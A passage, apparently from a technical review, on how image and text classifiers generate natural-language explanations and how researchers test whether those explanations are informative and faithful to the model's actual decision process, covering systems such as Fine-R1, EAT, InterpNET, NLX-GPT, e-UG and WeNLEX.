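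*Fine-R1* compared training with and without reasoning on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On classes that appeared in the training data, training with reasoning lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 71.5%, while training without it raised accuracy to 80.9%. On new classes, accuracy was about 71% after either method, slightly lower than before training. He and colleagues think small models have trouble producing reasoning good enough to learn from.

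The researchers therefore taught the model how to reason first. They had a larger model write 404 examples that describe the picture, list likely classes, compare them and choose one, and then checked the results. Next, they used reinforcement training that contrasted pictures of similar classes. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model, Fine-R1, averaged 85.2%, up from 74.7%, and reached 81.4% on new classes.

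Fine-R1 shows that a model can reason in full sentences and still classify well. It doesn't show that the reasoning caused the improvement, because the answer-only model in the comparison had no training on contrasting pictures. He and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal features. It recognised 84.3% of birds with the features from before Fine-R1's training and 85.0% with those from after. The model had hardly improved at extracting visual details, so the gain probably came from better use of the details it could already extract. Its explanations also list several candidate classes before comparing them, so part of the classification happens before the model gives any reasons.

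Medical images allow a more direct test of what reasoning adds, because some commercial models let users switch it on and off. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Gemini-2.5-Flash and Seed1.5-VL with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped only marginally on most tasks, and Gemini did slightly worse with it on questions that needed a free-text answer. When they asked the same yes-or-no questions three times, reasoning also made the answers less consistent. Consistency fell by 8.8% for Gemini and 0.8% for Seed. A doctor who repeats a question might therefore get a different answer, with different reasons.

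Newer models are far more capable, but they still showed consistent weaknesses in seeing on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short picture questions that people find easy. The questions test basic perception rather than the naming of species or car models, but the weaknesses suggest one reason why reasoning in words may add so little to image classification. If a model has misjudged the shape of a bird's bill, writing more about the bill doesn't help it see the shape more accurately.

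## Which words count as an explanation

TENet trains on captions that people wrote to describe scenes, not to justify labels. A caption about a striped cat on a bed may be true without giving a reason to call the animal a cat.

The VQA-E collection gives a rough idea of how well captions work as explanations. It contains questions and answers about photographs, with automatically gathered explanations that *NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) describes as essentially captions. In *e-ViL* (2021), which compares systems that explain their answers about pictures, human judges found that only 66.5% of the VQA-E explanations supported the answer. People wrote the explanations in a similar collection, VQA-X, and judges in another study answered "yes" or "weak yes" for 91.4% of those.

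### Descriptions, definitions and explanations

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) requires an explanation to fit both the picture and the label, a standard that captions often fail. A description depends only on the picture, and a definition only on the label. The paper's example is a photograph of a western grebe, a water bird. Describing a large bird with a white neck and a black back would be accurate, but that description also fits a Laysan albatross. An explanation would mention the red eye, which the albatross lacks. A definition lists what is typical of the species, even if it isn't in the picture. When the paper's network wrote sentences from the species name alone, it described every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, including one that had none.

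Under this standard, an explanation justifies the label to a reader. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish such justification from introspection, which explains how the network arrived at the label, for instance by reporting a certain filter's high activation.

Their system works label-first. A classifier chooses one of 200 bird species, and a text generator then receives the image features and the species. Training minimises

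$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_{0:t}, I, C) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(C \mid \tilde{w})\bigr]$$

The first term measures how badly the network predicts each word of a human-written sentence, given the preceding words, the image $I$ and the species $C$. For the second term, the network generates a sentence $\tilde{w}$, and a separate classifier predicts the species from that sentence alone. The loss is lower when the classifier gives the correct species a higher probability.

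Since a word is either in a sentence or not, training can't adjust a finished sentence gradually. Instead, the network generates sample sentences, and training makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward, which is the probability the sentence classifier gives to the right species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this probability is 0.02 for "a white bird with grey wings" and 0.40 for a sentence that mentions a red eye. Training then gives the second sentence twenty times as much weight.

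The human-written sentences were a poor model for explanations. The sentence classifier identified the species from them only 22% of the time, far above chance (0.5%) but low for text meant to justify a species label. Hendricks and colleagues stress that nobody collected these sentences as explanations.

To see which parts of the system mattered, they trained five versions. They scored each sentence by how closely it resembled human sentences about each of the 200 species, and noted where the right species came in that ranking. Two experienced bird-watchers also ranked the five sentences for each of 91 pictures. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

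| The text generator uses | Average rank of the right species (1–200) | Bird-watchers' average rank (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only (description) | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Species only (definition) | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Image and species | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Image only, with the reward | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Image and species, with the reward | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The full system did best on both measures, so rewarding class-specific sentences seems to produce better explanations than describing the picture. But the bird-watchers only slightly preferred it to plain definitions, and with 91 pictures that difference could easily be due to chance.

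Giving the generator the species also risks producing false evidence for a wrong label. When the researchers gave it the label "painted bunting", a very colourful bird, for pictures of two other species, its sentences mentioned colours that were not there. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, concede that the reward only weakly ensures that the parts a sentence mentions are in the image. They therefore split each sentence into phrases and have a separate network, the critic, check each phrase against the picture. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) describes this method in more detail.

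### When a caption word explains a label

The same standard can be applied to single words. A word is evidence for a label if it appears more often in captions of photographs with that label than in other captions. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{tie} \mid \text{word})}{P(\text{no tie} \mid \text{word})} = \frac{P(\text{tie})}{P(\text{no tie})} \times \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{tie})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{no tie})}$$

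Suppose 3% of photographs contain a tie, and the captions use four words as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Word | Share of tie photographs | Share of other photographs | Chance of a tie, given the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 15% | 15% | 3% |
| striped | 6% | 1.5% | 11% |
| suit | 30% | 1% | 48% |
| tie | 40% | 0.1% | 93% |

A caption word is informative if it makes the label more likely and a reader can check it without already knowing whether the label is right. The word "two" is irrelevant because it leaves the chance of a tie at 3%. "Striped" is weak evidence for a tie, and "suit" is strong evidence. "Tie" raises that chance the most, but it is redundant because anyone who doubts the label will also doubt the word.

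In TENet's output for the cat photograph, "tie" is therefore redundant, and "striped" is informative only if it refers to the tie.

Whether a word is informative also depends on the alternatives. A white neck helps to tell a grebe from a crow but not from an albatross. It is harder to decide whether words for the surroundings count as explanations. "Snow" makes skis much more likely, and anyone can check whether the image shows snow, but the word doesn't help a reader decide whether the long thin object in the snow is a ski or a fence post.

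Sipper chose TENet's vocabulary by frequency, which favours words that fit many kinds of scene. COCO has labels and captions for the same photographs, so a researcher could calculate how much each word supports each label without collecting new data. The program could then output only the words that support a given label, leaving out the label's own name.

### Lists of attributes

Attributes are properties from a fixed list, such as "yellow throat", and experts choose them because they help to tell classes apart. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Where is the Model Looking At?*, built the Explainable Attribute-based Multi-task framework (EAT) on them. Like TENet, it has a shared backbone with heads for the label and for the words, but it then connects the two:

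1. One head makes a first prediction of the class, and others predict the attributes.
2. The network turns each of these predictions into an embedding, and a further layer block uses all the embeddings to predict the class again.
3. A weighted sum of the two class predictions gives the final label.
4. For each attribute, the program calculates how much the final class score would change if the numbers in its embedding changed slightly, and adds up the results. The three attributes with the highest totals go into the explanation.

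For the common yellowthroat, a bird, the top three attributes were its yellow throat, its grey underparts and the shape of its bill. EAT picks words for their estimated influence on a particular label, whereas TENet outputs the words that best fit the whole picture. However, the first prediction of the class also contributes directly to the label, so the attributes account for only part of it.

Hendricks and colleagues had avoided attributes because experts have to annotate them and every new class means revising the list. Xu and colleagues reduced the annotation work by describing each class once and giving all its pictures the same attributes. For a set of 1,945 aerial pictures of aircraft, they filled in 24 attributes for each of 17 types of aircraft, which took 408 entries instead of 46,680, and they finished within a day.

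The saving makes the explanations more like definitions, because a property of the species counts as present even in a photograph that doesn't show it, as with Koh and colleagues' bird concepts. Some attributes in a collection of scenes, such as "business", are not visible at all, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the network has to work out the scene before it can predict them.

They also argue that learning attributes makes the network attend to the object, because the background can't help it predict a throat colour. The background can help if every yellowthroat has the same attributes, because a network that recognises the species from the surrounding leaves can then predict its throat colour. But the network did attend more to the object. In heat maps for bird pictures, the average value on the bird was 3.7 times that of the background with an ordinary ResNet-50, and 6.0 times with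 EAT. This may be because many species share each attribute, which also made concept bottlenecks less sensitive to backgrounds. TENet's training could have the opposite effect, since caption words like "snow" and "slope" reward it for recognising the background.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe a related system, MTL-Net, in *Generating Visual and Semantic Explanations with Multi-Task Network*. It also ranks attributes by their contribution to the label, and it adds heat maps. The paper compares three methods of making these maps by how much each map influences the classification.

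### Sentences from a network's activations

In *InterpNET*, Barratt (2017) distinguishes captioning from explaining by the text generator's input. A captioner works from the picture, whereas an explainer should work from the network's reasoning, which Barratt takes to be in its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to a label. InterpNET joins the image features, the values in the classifier's hidden layers and the final class probabilities into one list and passes it to a text generator. The classifier is trained first, and training the text generator does not change it.

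Barratt used the same bird pictures as Hendricks and colleagues and scored the sentences with METEOR, which measures how well the words match human-written sentences and accepts synonyms:

| The text generator receives | METEOR |
|---|---|
| Image features only (captioning) | 32.2 |
| Class probabilities only | 35.0 |
| All activations, two hidden layers | 37.9 |
| All activations, three hidden layers | 31.7 |
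| Hendricks and colleagues' system | 29.2 |

Ordinary captioning accounts for 3 of the 8.7 points in the improvement from 29.2 to 37.9. The version that received only class probabilities had no access to the picture, so its sentences are close to what Hendricks and colleagues call definitions, yet it scored 35.0. Access to everything else added 2.9 points.

Barratt takes the higher scores as substantial evidence that the activations contain the network's reasoning. But METEOR only measures similarity to sentences by people who knew nothing about the network, so the higher scores may only mean that the activations contain more information about what such people would write. For a picture of a tree sparrow, the captioner and two versions of InterpNET produced exactly the same sentence, about a brown crown, brown primaries (wing feathers) and a brown belly, so a reader could not tell which was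 the caption.

### An answer and its reason in one text

NLX-GPT generates its answer and explanation as one text. It passes image features from CLIP to a small version of the language model GPT-2, which learns first to write captions and then from questions with answers and explanations. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) gives NLX-GPT's output format as "the answer is … because …". An older system, PJ-X, uses one model to choose the answer and another to explain it.

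Sammani and colleagues argue that generating the answer and explanation together connects the explanation to the reasoning behind the answer. However, NLX-GPT writes the answer first, so the words after "because" can depend on the answer but cannot change it.

They also propose a test called explain-predict, which resembles the reward for bird sentences. A separate language model receives the question and the explanation, without the picture or the answer, and tries to work out the answer. If the question is "what animal is this?" and the explanation mentions a long neck and black spots, it should answer "giraffe". The table shows how often it recovered the answer:

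| Collection | From human explanations | From NLX-GPT's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-X (questions about photographs) | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| ACT-X (activities in photographs) | 65.1% | 48.1% |
| e-SNLI-VE (statements about photographs) | 93.1% | 73.4% |

An irrelevant explanation should fail this test, but a redundant one can pass. e-SNLI-VE has only three possible answers, and an explanation's wording can reveal which one is right. An explanation that begins "just because" usually says the picture doesn't show whether the statement is true, and one with "cannot" usually means the statement is false. A language model could probably score well from these phrases alone.

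The skin-lesion experiment by Codella and colleagues is an extreme case. Someone without medical expertise sorted the pictures for each diagnosis into groups of similar-looking pictures, making 47 groups in all, and each picture's group served as its explanation. Since each group belongs to only one diagnosis, the group number would pass explain-predict perfectly. But "group 31" gives a doctor no reason for the diagnosis unless the doctor can see the other pictures in the group.

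An explanation can also be redundant because the answer makes it predictable. *e-ViL* criticises VQA-X for this. If the answer is that a woman is surfing, anyone could guess without seeing the photograph that the explanation will mention a wave and a surfboard. Sammani and colleagues check for something similar by asking the same question about several similar pictures. If the explanations hardly differ, they probably come from patterns learned in training.

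### Reasons that people wrote

In principle, the best training text is a reason that someone wrote to justify a particular answer. In 2021, the largest collection of such reasons for pictures was e-SNLI-VE, with about 430,000 examples. Each has a photograph, a statement and a label marking the statement as true, false or not settled by the picture.

People wrote the explanations as reasons, but for a different task. They judged each statement against a one-sentence caption, and the researchers later replaced the caption with the photograph it described. After this change, 36% of the explanations were low quality (incorrect), 22% were medium quality (correct, but with an obviously better alternative) and 42% were high quality. Some explanations referred to wording, for instance by calling one phrase a synonym of another, which makes no sense for a photograph.

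The merge also made some labels wrong, because a photograph shows details that a single caption leaves out. One caption describes a couple getting married but doesn't settle whether they are inside a church. Other captions of the same photograph make clear that the wedding is outdoors. When the researchers checked a sample of 535 examples by hand, 38.6% of the "unsettled" labels in it were wrong.

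The researchers removed explanations with words like "synonym" or "rephrasing" (4.6% of all examples) and used other filters to find more bad explanations and labels. For the validation and test sets, they also paid people to correct the unsettled labels and write new explanations to match. Judges then decided that 82.8% of the test explanations justified the answer at least weakly, and 55.1% clearly did. The training explanations may well be worse, since they only went through the filters.

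*e-ViL* also introduced e-UG, a system trained on this collection. An object detector first finds regions in the picture. UNITER, a network for pictures and text, then computes a list of numbers for each region and each word of the statement, taking all the other regions and words into account, and predicts the answer. GPT-2 then receives these lists, the statement and the predicted answer, and writes an explanation one word at a time. Human judges preferred its explanations to those of three earlier systems.

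One statement was that people were flying kites at the beach, but the picture showed a street. e-UG correctly labeled the statement false, with the explanation that people cannot fly kites while standing on a street. That explanation relates to the picture, unlike PJ-X's, which was that people cannot be "flying and flying at the same time". But it is a bad reason, because people can fly kites in a street. The original human-written explanation, that a construction site is not a beach, was better.

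### Reasons that experts had already written

Radiologists routinely explain their findings in their reports, so nobody has to commission these expert explanations. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, built a collection called MIMIC-NLE from 227,827 such reports. They looked for phrases like "compatible with" and "worrisome for", which often link an observation to a diagnosis. A program identified the findings in each sentence, and twelve rules determined which finding was the evidence and which was the diagnosis. For example, if a sentence mentions both consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pneumonia, the consolidation is the evidence.

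This produced 38,003 explanations. One of the researchers checked 100 and found that 92 correctly used the evidence to explain the diagnosis. A clinician who saw 50 of the X-rays rated the original explanations 3.2 out of 5 on average. The clinician sometimes disagreed with the radiologist, who may have known more about the patient, and some explanations referred to changes since an earlier X-ray that the clinician could not see.

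Rio-Torto and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. About 77% of the explanations mention the same finding, lung opacity (a cloudy area on the X-ray). In about 15%, the program found no evidence, sometimes because there was none. One reads "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema", which gives the diagnosis (fluid in the lungs) without a reason.

With such uniform evidence, a system can get high scores by mentioning lung opacity nearly every time. Kayser and colleagues measured how often three systems named exactly the same evidence as the radiologist. The system with the highest score, 78.0%, received the clinician's lowest average rating, 2.60. Lung opacity supports several diagnoses, so mentioning it does little to show why an X-ray suggests pneumonia and not a collapsed lung. The position, size and shape of the cloudy area would be more useful to a doctor, but the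 measure doesn't include them.

### What explanations cost

Hind and colleagues cite four earlier studies of text to support their claim that adding a reason takes an annotator little extra time. In one of them, from 2007, people highlighted the passages that justified their label. This took them twice as long as labelling alone, according to *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022). The survey also cites a warning that people who choose the right label may still give an invalid reason, because explaining takes deeper knowledge than labelling.

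The payments in *ER-Test* (2022), another study of text, suggest a smaller difference. Online workers received 25 cents for a label, 35 cents for a label with an explanation, and 30 cents for an explanation alone. The researchers based these rates on rough guesses of how long each task would take. At those rates, explanations for all of COCO's 118,287 training photographs would cost about $12,000 if people wrote them while labelling, and about $35,000 if they wrote them afterwards. Good explanations of pictures would probably cost more.

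Checking quality adds to the expense. For Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a collection of questions about film scenes, workers had to pass an exam before they could write questions, answers and reasons. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) reports that software checked the submissions and the lead researcher reviewed them every 48 hours. Judges later found that 87.9% of the reasons supported the answer at least weakly, a slightly smaller share than for VQA-X.

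Collecting explanations costs less when a system needs fewer of them. WeNLEX, the X-ray system by Rio-Torto and colleagues, can work with five human explanations for each of seven diagnoses, or 35 in all. It is trained to generate sentences for each diagnosis that resemble the human ones as a group, so nobody has to write an explanation for each X-ray. The researchers also made a version for people without medical training by replacing the medical examples with simplified ones. With so few examples needed, a hospital could ask its best radiologists to write them and could check every one.

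## Whether the words reflect how the label was reached

An explanation word can fit a photograph, and even help a reader check the label, without describing anything the network relied on to choose that label. A network with only two features can show how this happens.

### A true word that is not a reason

Suppose a backbone turns each photograph into two features. One, $h_1$, rises with the long, narrow shape of a tie, and the other, $h_2$, rises with stripes. As in TENet, one head outputs a label and another outputs a word:

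$$z_{\text{tie}} = -3 + 6h_1, \qquad z_{\text{striped}} = -3 + 6h_2$$

In a photograph of a striped tie, both features are 1, so both logits are 3 and both outputs have a probability of 95%. Setting one feature at a time to 0 gives:

| Features left | Probability of "tie" | Probability of "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and stripes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shape only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stripes only | 0.05 | 0.95 |

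Removing the stripes feature removes the word "striped" but doesn't change the label. The word describes the tie accurately and comes from the same backbone as the label, but it isn't a reason for the label, because the network would be just as confident about a plain tie.

If the label head is instead $z_{\text{tie}} = -3 + 2h_1 + 4h_2$, the outputs for this photograph stay the same, but removing the stripes cuts the probability of "tie" to 27%, so the stripes are a reason for the label in this network. Sipper's scores compare outputs with COCO's labels and captions, so they would be identical for the two networks on this photograph. Telling the networks apart requires changing the features or the photograph and seeing what happens to the label.

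The example also shows a weakness in InterpNET, which relies on Barratt's assumption that a classifier's activations represent its reasoning. In the first network above, the activations include $h_2$, which the label does not depend on, and nothing in the training would stop the text generator from using it.

Real networks have thousands of features, so they could use some for the label and others for the explanation. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, think a large network could plausibly learn to label and to imitate human explanations equally well without sharing information between the two tasks. They therefore devised two tests of how closely a network's labels and explanations are connected.

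### Adding noise and hiding words

Wiegreffe and colleagues worked with text, training the 220-million-parameter version of the language model T5 to output an answer followed by an explanation. The training data were e-SNLI, the text-only dataset that e-SNLI-VE draws on, and two versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions.

They also considered a words-first design, but the explanations in CoS-E often didn't contain enough information. On one version of the dataset, a model given the answer options and a human-written explanation chose correctly 84.8% of the time, compared with 90.4% when it was also given the question.

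Their test of *robustness equivalence* adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If connected processes produce the label and the explanation, both should break down at about the same noise level. If only one breaks down, the connection can't be strong. The researchers scored the labels by counting how many changed. To score the explanations, they trained one model to answer from the question alone and another to answer from the question and an explanation, and took the difference in accuracy.

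On all three collections, labels and explanations withstood moderate noise and failed together under heavy noise. One question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Up to a noise variance of 15, T5 answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation. At 20, the answer was garbled and the explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

However, the two-feature network would pass this test perfectly. If separate random noise of the same size is added to each feature, the label fails when the noise in $h_1$ falls below −0.5, and the word fails when the noise in $h_2$ does. Each output fails 0.6% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 31% of the time if it has a standard deviation of 1. The failure rates match at every noise level, even though the label and the word depend on different features.

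The test of *feature importance agreement* is more demanding. The researchers measured how strongly the label responded to a small change in each input word, hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most, and retrained the model on the rest. If this worsens the explanations more than hiding random words does, the explanations must depend on some of the same words as the label. They also ran the test in reverse, hiding the words that mattered most to the explanation and checking the labels. T5 passed both ways on all three collections.

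A version of this test for pictures would detect a network that chose the label "heron" because of the reeds but based its explanation on the bird. It might not detect the two-feature network, because hiding the tie removes its shape and its stripes together. The label and the word would then seem to depend on the same thing.

Wiegreffe and colleagues say that their tests check properties that are necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanations. Failing would have been strong evidence against T5's explanations, but passing leaves open whether they are faithful. The results are also little evidence about TENet, because its heads lack the link that T5 has between answer and explanation. T5 writes its answer first, so every word of the explanation can depend on the answer, and this alone would make the two fail together.

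In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) report another problem with the score for explanation quality. The score should be highest when an explanation simply repeats the predicted label, because nothing agrees with the label better. On e-SNLI, such explanations scored −1.7 points on average, with large differences between runs, which means that giving a model the answer had not helped it predict the answer. The score worked better on CoS-E, at 18 and 21 points. Chan and colleagues blame the general knowledge that the scoring models already have, which makes it hard to isolate what the explanation adds. They also point out that repairing the score would not be enough, because an explanation that only repeats the label would then score highest while revealing almost nothing about how the model reached that label.

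### What happens when the explainer sees less

Another approach is to change what the text generator receives. The master's thesis *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) did this with e-UG, whose generator normally receives the classifier's features, the question and the predicted answer. For e-SNLI-VE, the "question" is the statement to be judged. The table gives METEOR scores, which measure similarity to human-written explanations.

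| The text generator receives | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer (published result) | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Features, question and answer (Ambsdorf's rerun) | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| Features only | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Question and answer only | 21.6 | 19.2 |
| Answer only | 18.0 | 8.8 |

A generator given only the answer reached 81% of the published score on VQA-X and 45% on e-SNLI-VE. The difference makes sense because VQA-X has 3,129 possible answers and e-SNLI-VE has three, so "tennis" suggests much more about the expected explanation than "false" does.

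The row above is more damaging for text scores. A generator given the question and answer, but nothing from the picture or the classifier's features, scored about as well as the full system, and on VQA-X it beat Ambsdorf's rerun. Its explanations could still be absurd. In one example, the picture showed someone riding a horse, and the statement said that a person was ordering an omelette at a diner. The full system explained that nobody can do both at once, while the generator without the features explained that nobody can be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time. METEOR barely penalized such faults, so a high score can't show that an explanation is faithful, or even that it used the picture.

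Ambsdorf therefore measured faithfulness separately. A technique called integrated gradients estimates how much each input contributed to an output. Applied to the answer and to the explanation, it gives two lists of contributions, $r_a$ and $r_e$, and the score is their cosine similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$S = \frac{1 + \cos(r_a, r_e)}{2}$$

A score of 1 means the same inputs mattered in the same proportions to the answer and the explanation, and unrelated lists score 0.5. An input that counted for the answer and against the explanation lowers the score.

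Ambsdorf expected that removing the question and the answer would make the explanations more faithful. e-UG's classifier has already processed the question, so a generator that receives it again can write a standard explanation without using the classifier's features. Separate scores for the text and the picture give a mixed result:

| The text generator receives | e-SNLI-VE, text | e-SNLI-VE, picture | VQA-X, text | VQA-X, picture |
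|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Features and answer | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Features and question | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Features only | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Question and answer only | 0.45 | – | 0.60 | – |

As the extra inputs were removed, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.65 for the text of e-SNLI-VE, as predicted, but fell from 0.64 to 0.49 on VQA-X. On VQA-X, the generator with no access to the classifier's features scored 0.60, higher than the one that had to rely on them. Ambsdorf suspects that VQA-X, with 29,500 training examples, is too small for the system to learn features that serve both classification and explanation. It is also possible that the score partly measures something other than faithfulness.

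The picture columns matter most for image classification, and their results are discouraging. On e-SNLI-VE, the values there stay close to 0.5, about what two unrelated lists would give. One possible reason Ambsdorf considers is that the picture had little influence on most words in the explanations, so the measured contributions were mostly noise.

Individual examples show what the scores can and can't detect. When e-UG was asked about protective gear in a photograph of a skateboarder, it answered "no" and explained "he is skateboarding". The skateboarder and the board had counted slightly against the answer but in favour of the explanation, and the picture score was 0.03. This looks like a real case of unfaithfulness. For a snowboarder, the picture score was 0.97, even though the explanation mentioned snow and the snowy part of the picture had contributed almost nothing. The system had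 probably learned to associate snowboards with snow.

Similar contributions don't guarantee similar reasoning either. Ambsdorf imagines two programs that each receive a pair of numbers, such as (12, 3). One outputs the second number. The other outputs −1 if the second number is zero and 1 otherwise. Both depend entirely on the second number, but they do different things with it. Ambsdorf argues that such coincidences are unlikely to persist over thousands of hard questions. That is reasonable for networks that score close to 1, but e-UG does not score close to 1.

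Two other measures in the thesis track how confident the classifier remains in its answer without the inputs that mattered most to the explanation, or with only those inputs. Neither correlated with the similarity score. Until researchers know why such measures disagree, a good result on only one is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Turning the explanation back into a picture

Rio-Torto and colleagues tried to build faithfulness into the training itself. Their X-ray system, WeNLEX, learns in four steps:

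1. A classifier processes an X-ray and predicts diagnoses, such as pneumonia, and visible evidence, such as lung opacity.
2. For each predicted diagnosis, a text encoder combines the image features, the predictions and the name of the diagnosis into an embedding of 768 numbers. After training, a decoder can turn this embedding into a sentence.
3. Another network turns the embedding into a new grey picture.
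4. The classifier processes the new picture. The loss is lower if the new picture produces features like those of the original X-ray and leads the classifier to the same prediction for that diagnosis.

A separate loss keeps the sentences close to the human-written ones. In step 4, the target is the classifier's own prediction, even when it is wrong, so the explanations also have to fit the classifier's mistakes.

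An X-ray can have several diagnoses, and its features contain information about all of them. WeNLEX therefore averages the features of the new pictures before comparing them with the original:

$$L_{\text{features}} = \Bigl\lVert F(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\tilde{x}_i) \Bigr\rVert$$

Here $F$ gives the classifier's features, $x$ is the original X-ray, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the picture made from the explanation of diagnosis $i$. Suppose the original has features (2, 4), and the pictures for two diagnoses have features (3, 1) and (1, 5). Their average is (2, 3), which is 1 away from the original's features.

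This is an ingenious way to connect words to a classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that the words give the reasons for the label. The loss counts every feature, whether or not the label depends on it. In the two-feature network, mentioning the stripes would help reproduce $h_2$ and so lower the loss, although the label doesn't depend on $h_2$. WeNLEX also takes its features from an early part of the classifier, where they still describe the general appearance of the X-ray.

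The loss for repeating the prediction concentrates on the diagnosis, but a sentence that only named the diagnosis might satisfy it, because the picture-making network could learn to produce a typical example of that diagnosis. WeNLEX also makes the picture from the embedding, not from the finished sentence, so the embedding could carry information that the reader never sees, much like the leakage in concept bottlenecks.

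### Covering what the explanation mentions

Rio-Torto and colleagues tested the finished explanations by adapting the masking test from *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, in which people covered the parts of a picture that the text mentioned. For the X-rays, a medical AI model called CheXagent drew boxes around those parts. The researchers then covered the boxed areas and counted how often the classifier changed its decision.

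They also check whether each explanation mentions the findings that the classifier predicted as evidence. They score this with F1, which combines the share of mentioned findings that the classifier predicted with the share of predicted findings that the explanation mentions. A perfect score is 100, and rare findings count as much as common ones.

| System | Decisions changed by masking | Evidence F1 |
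|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised, classifier trained jointly | 97.6% | 10.4 |
| WeNLEX, classifier trained jointly | 95.7% | 10.6 |
| WeNLEX, post-hoc | 91.5% | 9.4 |
| WeNLEX, post-hoc, without the two losses in step 4 | 92.0% | 7.6 |
| As above, with another method of imitating human sentences | 94.7% | 4.9 |

The fully supervised system learned from a human-written explanation for every diagnosis it had to explain. Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that such systems produce plausible explanations that reflect the annotators' reasoning instead of the classifier's. Yet masking changed the most decisions in this system, and it moved the classifier's scores by 0.57 on average, compared with about 0.33 for both full versions of WeNLEX. If the masking test measures faithfulness, the supervised explanations were the most faithful, which contradicts the main argument for WeNLEX.

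The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the fully supervised system and the jointly trained WeNLEX each had their own classifier, and some classifiers' decisions may be easier to change than others. The three post-hoc versions in the table share one classifier, so they are easier to compare. Among those, adding the two losses meant to ensure faithfulness barely changed the masking result, from 92.0% to 91.5%. The version with the worst evidence score changed the most decisions, at 94.7%, even though its sentences for each diagnosis were very similar.

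A likely reason is that almost any sentence about a chest X-ray leads CheXagent to cover a large or important part of the lungs. The researchers report no test with boxes of the same size in random places. A score of 91.5% would be impressive if random boxes changed 30% of decisions, but it would mean very little if they changed 90%. Every version here scores above 91%, whereas in the earlier study of photographs the test at least clearly separated the best system from the other two.

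Even with random boxes for comparison, masking would show only that the label depended on something in the covered area. Covering a striped tie, for example, removes its shape, colour and stripes at once. The test is more informative when the label doesn't change, because then the explanation can't have given the whole reason.

The evidence scores rise from 7.6 to 9.4 with the two losses, but all the scores are very low. The jointly trained version's 1.2-point lead over the post-hoc one is also about as large as the usual variation between post-hoc runs that differ only in their random starting point. More seriously, the measure can't show whether the diagnosis was based on the evidence, because the classifier outputs the two side by side, as TENet does with words and labels. An explanation could name exactly the evidence that the classifier predicted even if the diagnosis came from something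 else.

### Training models to report what mattered

If researchers can measure which inputs affect a decision, they can also train a model to mention them. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried this with two language models that classified short texts. For each word $w$ in a text $x$, they calculated its influence on the model's own prediction $\hat{y}$:

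$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without } w)$$

In "I hate waking up early", the most influential word is "hate". They trained the models to give that word when asked what mattered most, or to edit the text accordingly. The test was whether the prediction changed when they followed the model's explanation. The table shows how often it did for the larger model, on posts that were either positive or negative:

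| The model has to | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank out the most important word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Edit the text to reverse the prediction | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The trained model's success rate of 25.5% was fairly close to the limit, which is low because most predictions don't depend on a single word. Even the words that Doi and colleagues found by trying every possibility changed the untrained model's prediction only 30.4% of the time. With just two possible answers, no other single word could have done better for that model.

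Training only on correct labels mostly didn't help, so the improvement came from the explanations. On another collection, though, the same model became slightly worse at two of the three tasks. The explanations were also very simple, and Doi and colleagues did only limited testing of longer ones.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, go further by letting models write free-form explanations. The researchers insert a word into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to explain why. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer doesn't change, the explanation should leave it out. Reinforcement learning then rewards the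 model when its explanations follow this rule.

Success is measured by the correlation between whether an inserted word influenced the model's answer and whether the explanation mentions that word. The correlation is 0 for a model that mentions every inserted word or none. Training raised it from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it reached 0.69 on a collection of questions not used in training. If influential and irrelevant insertions were equally common, and the model omitted influential words as often as it mentioned irrelevant ones, a correlation of 0.66 would mean that about 83% of the explanations were right about the inserted word.

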